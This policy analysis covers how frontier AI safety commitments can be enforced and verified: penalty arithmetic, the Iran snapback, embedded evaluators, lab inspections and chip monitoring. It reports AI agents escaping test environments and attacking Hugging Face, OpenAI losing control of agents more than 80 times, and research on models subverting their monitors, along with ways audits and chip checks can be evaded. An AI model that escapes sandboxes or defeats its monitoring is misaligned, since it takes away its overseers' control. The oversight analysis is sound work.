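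People who expect dangerous models next year and people who expect none for decades can both sign such a commitment, because it requires little of them until the capability appears. But the capability is hard to observe. In the ideal experiment, novices with a model and basic equipment would try to make a weapon, and evaluators would compare their success with that of a group without the model. Nobody can run that experiment, so evaluators approximate it. They can set laboratory tasks that use a harmless substitute, but in 2024 they mostly gave models simple tests that were easier than the real task. A model that fails an easier test is probably safe, but one that passes may still be of little use to a terrorist. Karnofsky notes that commitments can include a buffer, so that developers must take the precautions when tests suggest that the capability is near. A buffer gives developers more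 time but causes more false alarms.

An if-then commitment creates a duty but doesn't by itself set a penalty for ignoring it. A complete scheme needs a capability tripwire that makes a precaution mandatory and a conduct tripwire that triggers a sanction if the developer hasn't taken that precaution. Karnofsky suggested that regulators might enforce such commitments. The thresholds that developers set for themselves included only the capability tripwire (see "What did developers do when earlier promises came due?").

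*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews several proposed treaties and proposes a new one, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Under it, a developer that trains a model with more than a set amount of compute must undergo audits of the model, its information security and its governance. An international network of AI Safety Institutes oversees the audits and may pause development if it judges the risks unacceptable. Crossing the compute threshold therefore triggers an audit rather than an automatic pause. Compute works well as the trigger because it is a physical resource that outsiders can detect and count, and because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable.

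The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set the threshold for regulation anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Better algorithms also reduce the compute that a given capability requires, so a fixed threshold lets through more dangerous models every year. Some researchers want the threshold reviewed yearly, and others want it revised every couple of months.

Researchers also disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. Righetti, whom Scholefield and colleagues discuss, looks for tests that would convince policymakers that a model is dangerous enough to justify a pause. Miotti and Wasil would require developers to provide affirmative evidence that it is safe. This choice plausibly matters more than the exact FLOP threshold, because evaluations are often inconclusive, and when they are, the side with the burden of proof loses.

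A newer proposal replaces compute with a measure of the model itself. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki called for common limits that developers would commit not to cross until the ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* reports that Altman backed him. The limits would be based partly on "perplexity", which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one); lower values mean better predictions. The proposal includes a rule for lifting each limit, which many others lack. The industry would still have to agree on who decides that a limit has been crossed and what happens to a developer that crosses it.

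The metric also has to be made comparable across developers. The blog post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) objects that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Each token is then easier to predict, so a per-token comparison would make Anthropic's models appear much closer to the limit than they are. Measuring prediction per character would remove this distortion. Developers would still have to run the test on a shared text that none of them had used in training.

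### How large a penalty has to be

For a developer that weighs only money, cheating does not pay if the probability of detection times the penalty exceeds the gain:

p × F > G

If a breach would earn a developer $1 billion and has a 25 per cent chance of being detected, the penalty must exceed $4 billion for cheating to be unprofitable on average. If the law caps fines at 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, a company with a turnover of $50 billion can be fined at most $1.5 billion. Its expected fine is $375 million, so cheating leaves it $625 million better off on average. The same cap would be enough if the chance of detection rose above 67 per cent.

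A developer that has to give up the whole $1 billion gain when caught still keeps it three times out of four. Confiscation alone is therefore not enough to deter cheating, and the authorities would also need to be able to impose a fine of more than $3 billion.

The 3 per cent cap comes from the EU AI Act (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*). The three American states with frontier AI laws have far lower caps. The Illinois figures below are from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

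| Law | Maximum penalty | Expected penalty at 25% detection |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $375 million on a turnover of $50 billion |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $250,000 |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $250,000, then $750,000 |
| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $250,000, then $750,000 |

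California would have to prove 4,000 violations to reach $4 billion in fines, and Illinois would have to prove 1,334. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as similar enough to form a de facto national standard, but even if all three states fined the same first breach, the fines would total $3 million. Illinois attorney general Kwame Raoul conceded at the signing ceremony that "one could argue that $3 million is not enough", according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*.

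The arithmetic supports his view, at least for serious breaches. With a 25 per cent chance of detection, a $1 million fine amounts to an expected loss of $250,000, so it outweighs only gains smaller than that. A fine of this size can persuade a company to file a report or hire an auditor, since skipping these saves little, but it won't persuade one to delay a major model by three months. Pressure on those larger decisions has to come from elsewhere, such as lost customers or nervous investors.

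None of these laws is a complete tripwire either, because they specify the triggering event but set only a maximum fine. Officials decide whether to impose a fine and how large to make it, and the European Commission must first find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently.

The events that trigger penalties are better chosen. A large developer in Illinois can face a penalty for failing to comply with its own published safety framework, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and California has a similar rule. Breaking a voluntary promise therefore has legal consequences, although this also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague. The EU applies the 3 per cent cap to obstruction too, so a provider that supplies misleading information risks as large a fine as one that breaks a substantive rule. If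 the cap for obstruction were lower, a developer with something serious to hide would pay the smaller fine instead of answering.

### Penalties that keep companies away

If the scheme is voluntary, raising the fines can also discourage companies from joining. Even an honest company has to consider the penalties, because the people who check compliance make mistakes.

Suppose membership in the scheme is worth $300 million to a developer, through public trust and government contracts, and compliance costs $100 million, leaving a net gain of $200 million. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the scheme will fine it by mistake, the developer will join only if the fine is below $4 billion, because a 5 per cent chance of a $4 billion fine has an expected cost of $200 million.

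The same mistakes weaken deterrence, because honest developers can also be punished. Cheating now raises a developer's chance of a fine by 20 percentage points, from 5 to 25 per cent, so the fine must exceed $5 billion to outweigh a gain of $1 billion. But no honest company would join if the fine were above $4 billion, so no fine can both deter cheating and attract honest companies.

If the scheme's managers cut the rate of mistaken fines to 2 per cent, any fine between about $4.3 billion and $10 billion would work. If they instead raised the detection rate to 50 per cent and left the rate of mistaken fines at 5 per cent, any fine between about $2.2 billion and $4 billion would work. Designers of a voluntary scheme should therefore improve accuracy before they debate the size of the fines. A law avoids most of this problem because companies cannot opt out of it, though they can still keep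 a product out of a market. The Accord avoids it by having no fines, which plausibly made it easier to sign.

### Why the first alarm should bring an inspection

A tripwire can go off when nobody has broken a promise. Suppose developers commit breaches in 10 per cent of periods, and the monitoring system detects 80 per cent of breaches but raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of clean periods. Over 1,000 periods, the system would raise 80 alarms for the 100 breaches and 45 false alarms in the 900 clean periods. So 80 of the 125 alarms, or 64 per cent, would be real. A regulator who punished every alarm would punish an innocent developer more than one time in three.

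The share of alarms that are false rises as the pact works better. If developers breach it in only 2 per cent of periods, the same system produces 16 real alarms and 49 false ones, so only about a quarter of the alarms are real.

A second check can filter out most of the false alarms. Suppose that after each of the original 125 alarms, inspectors look at different evidence and are as accurate as the monitoring system. They confirm 64 of the 80 real alarms and only about 2 of the 45 false ones, so 97 per cent of the confirmed alarms are real.

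Inspection lets another 16 breaches go unpunished, so the fine has to be larger. This is worthwhile because honest developers lose much less to mistaken fines. If a developer can gain $1 billion by cheating, a regulator who punishes on the first alarm needs a fine of about $1.33 billion, and an honest developer can expect to lose $67 million per period. If the regulator inspects first, the fine rises to about $1.57 billion, but the honest developer's expected loss falls to about $4 million, so more companies will join.

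These figures assume that the inspectors' errors have nothing to do with the monitoring system's errors. Inspectors who only reread the same faulty logs will repeat the mistake. Inspection also takes time, and a dangerous model may be running in the meantime. The alarm can therefore set off a temporary hold at once, for example on a model's release, provided the developer can resume quickly if the inspectors find nothing. ("What can be done when cooperation appears to be feigned?" takes up the order of the steps that follow.)

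### The snapback in the Iran nuclear deal

The best-known automatic sanction is part of the 2015 agreement in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Its designers had to deal with the veto. If the UN Security Council had needed a new resolution to restore the sanctions, Russia or China could have blocked it. Resolution 2231 therefore reversed the question, so that the Council votes on whether to keep the sanctions lifted:

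1. A party that believes Iran is breaking the agreement takes its complaint to a joint commission. The commission, the foreign ministers and, if either side wants one, an advisory board have about 35 days to resolve it.
2. If the complaint remains unresolved, the party can notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance". This starts a clock of 30 days.
3. The Council votes on a resolution to continue the relief. If no member has proposed one within ten days, the Council's president has to.
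4. Unless the Council adopts that resolution, the old sanctions return when the 30 days end.

A permanent member that complains can veto the resolution in the third step, so it can bring the sanctions back alone.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom notified the Council on 28 August 2025. They offered to extend the deadline by up to six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 19 September a resolution to continue the sanctions relief failed, with four of fifteen votes in favour. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also failed with four votes a week later, and the sanctions returned on the night of 27 September.

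Iran did not meet the three countries' conditions within the 30 days, so the sanctions came back automatically and on schedule, against the wishes of Russia and China, two permanent members of the Security Council. The practical effect is more doubtful, because governments still have to enforce the sanctions, and Russia and China declared the move void.

Someone also had to trigger the snapback mechanism. Iran had been openly exceeding the agreement's limits since 2019, but the Europeans didn't trigger it until 2025, and they did so then partly because it was due to expire that October. The United States had tried to use it in 2020, two years after leaving the agreement, but thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members rejected its claim that it was still entitled to. A rule for AI should therefore specify exactly who may declare a breach, and whether a party that has left the pact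 still may.

An AI version would need a benefit that the authorities could withdraw, such as the antitrust waiver that Amodei requested. Congress could write the waiver to lapse 30 days after a confirmed breach unless an independent board votes to continue it. The developer would then have to win a vote to keep the waiver, whereas under ordinary rules it only has to prevent a decision to withdraw it. The Iranian snapback restored all the old UN sanctions at once, and officials are reluctant to impose a penalty that large for a small breach. Several benefits that can lapse one at a time would be easier to use in those cases.

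### Sanctions after the event

American authorities have so far responded to the July attack on Hugging Face mainly with general consumer law. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and knowingly tested dangerous models in an environment they could escape from. He writes that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it produced little beyond public material and redacted messages in response to his subpoenas.

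Bonta bases the case on California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. He wants the court to make OpenAI install monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. He also seeks the profits from the alleged misconduct and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports. No court has yet ruled whether OpenAI broke the law.

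Nobody can say how large the penalty would be. If the court counted each of 80 incidents once against the two named OpenAI entities, the penalty would be $400,000. But California courts have sometimes counted every misleading communication as a separate violation, and in 2022 an appeal court upheld a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. A developer deciding today whether to spend money on a safer testing environment therefore cannot usefully estimate the penalty it might avoid.

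In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said the company had worked extensively and transparently since the attack to deal with misaligned model activity, including by publishing technical and independent reports, strengthening its safeguards and creating a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. He added that OpenAI would continue to engage constructively with the attorney general's office.

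OpenAI's complaint about being singled out is partly fair, because Anthropic has also disclosed attacks by its agents and a sanction fixed in advance would have applied to both companies. But incidents at other companies don't show whether OpenAI's own assurances were misleading. OpenAI's claim of transparency is hard to reconcile with Bonta's account of the subpoenas, and the court will be able to compare the two.

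The figure of more than 80 incidents came from OpenAI itself. If a tripwire fines developers for every incident they report, they will put less effort into finding incidents. It is better to penalise them for failing to report an incident within a set time. American aviation regulators similarly tend to waive the penalty for pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential system that NASA runs.

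The Federal Trade Commission has been slower to accuse anyone. It opened an inquiry in the summer and confirmed it on 30 September. An official told ABC News that the inquiry concerned possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers (*FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). On 14 October the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for information of more than 50 pages each, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación* (2026). On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). By early November it had announced no formal action against either company.

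An inquiry burdens a company even if it leads to no penalty. Infobae also reports that Anthropic told prospective investors the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. The inquiry extends to METR, which both companies had used to analyse incidents. Evaluators who expect a subpoena may work more carefully, or may put less in writing.

Deception law gives voluntary promises some legal force. If a company falsely told the public that it was following the Accord, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive. The FTC would have to show that the statement was specific enough to mislead people, which would be difficult with a phrase like "robust internal controls".

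A case of this kind can also set up a tripwire for later violations. The FTC often ends a first case with an order that tells the company what it must do, then seeks fines if the company breaks the order. Facebook accepted such an order on privacy in 2012 and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating it. If Bonta wins his injunction, the court will likewise have specified what OpenAI's testing environment must contain, and the next dispute can be about whether OpenAI built it.

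## How can an outsider check that a promised step was taken?

If a court orders OpenAI to build a safer testing environment, someone will have to check whether the company did, and the same is true of voluntary promises. Outsiders can read what a developer publishes, audit the company, work inside it as embedded evaluators, send inspectors into every part of its laboratory, or monitor its chips. These methods differ mainly in how much control the developer has over what the outsider sees. Each is roughly harder to cheat than the one before, and harder to get a developer to accept.

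### Reading published documents

Anyone can compare what a company promised with what it published later. In May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* made this comparison for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to how dangerous a model is. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to define the fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. When it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections, it had already dropped this promise from the policy.

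Anthropic replied that the 2023 text was outdated, and later added that its current policy set capability thresholds for the fourth level. Obsolete answered that the policy still lacked the detailed "warning sign evaluations" originally promised. Anthropic did not note the change in its main version history, but discussed it in a marked-up PDF linked from the same page.

The comparison worked because the promise was specific and the old versions were still online. It could show what Anthropic had written, but not whether the third-level protections worked. A company can also mislead readers without lying, by publishing its good results, leaving out the bad ones and keeping its wording too vague to check.

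Specialists can check more, especially if the company answers their questions. METR (2026) reviewed the section of an Anthropic risk report on the danger of models automating research and development, and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then updated its review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make. According to the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic supplied a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. But the company's argument relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal test suites and monitoring for signs that research was speeding up. METR did not review the decision to leave that evidence out.

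### Structured audits

In a structured audit, an outside team works through an agreed set of questions and has access to models, records or staff for a limited time. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes confirmatory assessments from robustness assessments. In a confirmatory assessment, the outside team examines how the developer ran its own tests and whether those tests support the developer's conclusions. In a robustness assessment, the team uses its own methods.

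Confirmatory work can expose a careless analysis, but it will probably miss a danger that the developer never tested for. Independent testing can find such dangers. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has given outside teams early versions of its models and let them apply their own methods. For GPT-5, these teams tested long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and hacking, among other things.

The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack shows how much a short visit limits an audit. According to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI over copyright, two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit first got two days on site. OpenAI then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident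 or missing key details.

Auditors who don't have time to check every training run have to sample. Suppose a developer carries out 400 training runs in a year and four of them break its own rules. An auditor who picks 20 runs at random has a 19 per cent chance of including at least one of the four. If the developer picks the 20 runs, it can leave out all four.

A developer can also hide problems before a visit, or give auditors a safer version of a model than the one its staff use. Auditors can counter this by choosing the sample themselves, visiting at short notice, and confirming that the model they test is the one in use. But the developer has to grant them the rights to do this, and a developer with something to hide will bargain over those rights.

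### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators stay inside the company, so it cannot prepare for them as it would for a visit. Anthropic writes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that they can observe models during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and speak directly to employees. They could therefore learn whether a developer follows its safety practices day to day. Anthropic also concedes that no standards exist yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. Each developer has had to work out its own terms.

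Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models' neural networks. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team is walled off from its METR colleagues, which matters because METR also assesses Anthropic's competitors.

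OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November. It gave each of four organisations a question of its own. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the first assignment, and thezvi quotes OpenAI's terms for the others:

- Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to subvert their own controls or those of their successors. Its team will look at training, evaluations and internal use, and at whether the models' reasoning would give such attempts away.
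- METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. A broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring still depends on agreement about its scope.
- Transluce will judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. The two sides also intend a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would cover how test results affect decisions to release a model.
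- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs. It will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers but will also publish some findings.

The table compares the two companies' terms. The information on Apollo's access comes partly from UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR's funding comes from individual donors, philanthropic organisations and public bodies.

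| | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessors, without customer data, privileged information or model architecture | What each agreed question requires; for Apollo, only agreed claims, models and periods |
| **Duration** | Amodei promised ongoing access; the length of METR's stay is unclear | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce; unclear for METR and Goodfire |
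| **Choice of staff** | Anthropic chose METR and encouraged its own employees to work directly with the team | OpenAI chose the four, approves team members in many cases, and selects the employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names |
| **Payment** | METR takes no money from AI companies | The same for METR; unclear for the other three |
| **Redaction** | Narrowly defined categories; METR may publicly question a redaction | For Apollo, confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable |
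| **Right to publish** | Anthropic has no veto over findings on risks, incidents and practices | Apollo will publish two reports; Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

METR works under both arrangements, so its two assignments are the easiest to compare. At Anthropic it can look across the company, while at OpenAI its scope is one training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed, so METR's small size (fewer than 50 full-time staff) doesn't explain the difference.

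The narrower scope matters especially for verification. Thezvi points out that none of the four assessments addresses whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, the first task Amodei gave to embedded evaluators. Apollo may well discover that a model tried to disable its monitoring, which would be valuable but wouldn't show whether OpenAI prepares a safety case before each large training run, as Altman says it does. Transluce's second assessment would come closer, because it would show how the company uses its test results.

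### The dispute over Altman's pledge

Critics say this is not the "employee-like access" Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have a very narrow scope, that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI employee, called Altman's phrase "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly.

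OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, and ITPro reports that it expects further embedded engagements in the longer term. OpenAI also says assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance. Some of the criticism is more about form than substance. An evaluator with a narrow question may not need every Slack channel, and four organisations with different skills could find things that one large team would miss.

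An employee can notice a problem that nobody assigned to them, but outside assessors work under terms that make this difficult. According to UA.News, OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. It agreed not to withhold data merely because the data might reflect badly on it. Apollo will struggle to check whether OpenAI keeps to this, since it cannot see the withheld data. Nightingale's researchers think the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

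Apollo secured one useful protection, the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. If OpenAI withholds a set of training records, Apollo can report that it could not assess the question they bear on. Readers will then know not to treat that question as settled, even though they can't learn what the records contain.

### Anthropic's redactions

Anthropic's terms are better on most of these points, but they have critics too. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared exposing trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks said Anthropic then became more open. Researchers and evaluators still worried that developers could influence reviews by limiting publication and controlling access, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level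 access to its models*.

The same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, a model would be harder to monitor if its architecture let it reason in a form that people cannot read. METR's team is not allowed to see details of the architecture. Anthropic has a legitimate reason to protect its designs from rivals, but METR cannot tell its readers whether this exclusion hides something important. With an ordinary redaction, METR at least knows what it had to remove and can object publicly without revealing the text.

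METR's terms are also the best Anthropic offers. The company is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in that tier. A company could therefore announce a long list of evaluators, most of whom cannot publish an unwelcome result without its approval.

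### Who picks and pays the evaluator

Both companies chose their evaluators, who may want to be chosen again. In CNBC (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked whether an auditor would lose business after an unfavourable report. METR is less exposed to this pressure than most evaluators. It announced in August that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months, and it took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face inquiry. But it still depends on the developers for access, which they can decline to renew.

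Anthropic writes that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially. Yet it is paying Accenture directly for its contribution because, it says, the work is urgent and no settled funding system exists. This conflicts only partly with its standard, since Accenture is a very large firm that could afford to lose the contract. In the long term, Anthropic wants pooled or government sources to fund the work.

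A licensing scheme would change the incentives further. The policy nonprofit Fathom proposes that governments license "independent verification organisations" to test whether developers meet safety criteria. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that without government oversight, evaluators who depend on the big laboratories for revenue may start "rubber-stamping". In September, California's governor signed two bills, one setting up a framework for such organisations and the other a registry of AI auditors. But a developer that can choose among licensed auditors can still look for a lenient one, so it would help if the regulator assigned auditors.

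Even well-funded evaluators with good access can miss things. A developer can move a sensitive decision to a meeting the evaluators don't attend, or answer only what they ask. After months of working alongside the developer's staff, evaluators may also come to like them and give them the benefit of the doubt. Rotating the team helps, but new evaluators have to learn the company's systems from scratch.

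### Why verification depends on insiders

Outsiders often don't know what to ask for. An employee can tell them which logs exist, which test the team distrusts, or whether a manager overruled a warning last week. Von Arx says employees "help you find your blind spots". Employees need to feel safe talking to outsiders, though, and in early October OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety: Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

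Korbak had been the main technical contact for the METR investigators. He wrote that OpenAI told him, orally and without details, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI actually fired him because he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

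Balesni wrote that he was told in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. In an open letter, the three researchers said he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

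OpenAI disputes this account. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company says an investigation found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and refers to a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter describes. It also says that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that it generally keeps employment matters private.

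Outsiders cannot settle the matter from these two accounts, because OpenAI has not said which information the three mishandled, and Korbak says nobody told him either. The accounts may also conflict less than they seem to, since someone whose job is to talk to METR can still break a rule about what to tell METR.

One of Korbak's fears, that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, is easier to check. OpenAI said in October that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and in November it signed one with METR, although for less than METR had asked. The contract counts against the worst version of his prediction.

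The dismissals can damage verification even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. Employees who don't know what their colleagues did wrong must guess how much they may tell an evaluator, and cautious employees will say very little. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders, though he is an interested party reporting what others told him. A company that wants to reassure its staff could publish its rule on what they may tell evaluators, with examples of what it allows.

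The November terms add to the difficulty. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so the employee has no way to report a problem discreetly. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule has a reasonable purpose, since employees can be mistaken. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

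The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed the simpler measure of letting evaluators interview developers' staff in private. This would also benefit an honest developer, because evaluators could report that they had asked employees in confidence and heard nothing alarming.

### Inspectors throughout a laboratory

Neither the American nor the Chinese government will trust evaluators chosen by the other country's companies. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that the two countries inspect each other's leading laboratories under a scheme called Whole-Lab Inspection. Inspectors would have broad physical access to each company and read-only access to its internal communications, work logs, code and records of computer use. They could question employees and visit data centres, but not operate anything.

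Companies would need to build little, because most already log their experiments and record much of what employees do on their screens. The inspectors could have AI systems search these records for possible violations and examine the suspicious cases themselves. For instance, to enforce a ban on AI systems that do AI research on their own, they could start with the jobs that use the most compute and ask what each is for. They could also measure a model before and after post-training (the later training that sharpens particular skills) and object if its general capabilities had risen too far.

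Such inspectors could check promises that no published document or short audit can cover, including a limit on how long agents may work without supervision. They would miss an undeclared laboratory. In a declared one, staff could agree to keep certain work out of the logs, though hiding a large project this way would require many people to stay silent. The article suggests that inspectors might use the company's own AI agents to search its records, but the company would then control the tool used to check it. Trusted outside systems, which the article also mentions, would be safer.

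The main objection to inspection is that the inspectors would learn the company's trade secrets and report them to a rival state. The article argues that inspection would change little because states can already steal them through spies, bribed employees or cyberattacks. This is only partly convincing. Theft takes effort, often yields fragments, and becomes harder as companies improve their security, whereas an inspector could read the whole code repository legally. A lagging country could also use what it learned to catch up, which would give the leading country less reason to sign.

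The article compares the scheme to the nuclear inspections in which Russians and Americans visited each other's bases and counted warheads. Those inspectors learned very little about how the weapons worked, because the host could cover the warheads before the count. A training log has no obvious equivalent of a cover, because the inspector has to read it to know whether the training was allowed. Governments' political will to sign, which the article calls the only missing ingredient, depends heavily on what the inspectors would see.

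### Checks on chips and data centres

It is easier to count chips than to inspect ideas. A few companies make nearly all the advanced chips, so the two governments could demand these companies' production and sales records and compare the totals with the number of chips in declared data centres. A large discrepancy would suggest a hidden project. Satellite images and electricity use would provide a second source of evidence.

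But the count would have to be very accurate. If the world had ten million advanced chips and inspectors could account for 99 per cent of them, 100,000 would still be missing, as many as xAI's Colossus data centre had when it opened in 2024. If they were Nvidia H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, they could reach 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, in about seven hours. A count can therefore rule out a secret programme as large as the leading companies' own, but it could miss one large enough to break a strict agreement.

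Knowing where a chip is doesn't show how it is being used. The same hardware can answer customers' questions in the morning and train a forbidden model at night. To tell the two apart without reading the company's data, inspectors need technical monitoring, such as a device that records a small sample of a chip's traffic so that they can rerun that part of the work and compare the results. A state that wanted to cheat could try to disguise its workloads or tamper with the device. Sceptics of a slowdown argue that no existing system of this kind would withstand a determined government.

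A 2025 design combines six largely independent approaches so that verification doesn't rely on any single check. It aims to oversee AI work on thousands of advanced chips while keeping the content of that work confidential. One approach uses security features built into the chips, and two use separate monitoring devices attached to them. The other three rely on people and include programmes for whistleblowers. A state that bypassed the chips' security features would still have to evade the separate devices and keep its engineers quiet.

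The benefit of layers depends on how independent they are. If each of the six had a 40 per cent chance of catching a given violation, and they failed independently, together they would catch it about 95 per cent of the time. If one trick could defeat all the hardware and one threat could silence all the staff, the six layers would amount to two, and they would catch the violation only 64 per cent of the time.

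The main objection is that many of the technologies in the design still have to be built and tested against serious attempts to defeat them, which could take years. The design would also need safeguards against abuse, because a government able to see what every large cluster of chips is doing could use that knowledge against companies at home. States could set up the whistleblower programmes much sooner, since these need no new hardware. The programmes would depend on employees believing that they can report a violation without losing their jobs or, in some countries, their freedom.

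## What did developers do when earlier promises came due?

Developers have made public promises about safety since 2023, and some have now come due. Researchers have scored one large set of commitments that developers made to a government. In a few cases, a developer has also reached or approached a threshold it had set for itself.

### The 2023 commitments to the White House

Sixteen companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. The White House did not set up a way to check what the companies did afterward.

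In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined what the sixteen companies could show by the end of 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each tied to a passage of the original text. For example, the commitment to protect model weights became three indicators, covering security practices, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights.

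A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed that it had met the indicator. The researchers did not count leaks, press reports or outside analysis. They collected the documents by hand and used an AI search tool to find more. Two researchers then separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

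The average company scored 53 per cent. OpenAI came top with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73), and Apple came last with 13. The averages for each commitment varied even more:

| Commitment | Average | A detail behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Many companies passed automatically because they make neither |
| Public reporting | 64% | All sixteen described what their models can do |
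| Research on risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empower their trust and safety teams |
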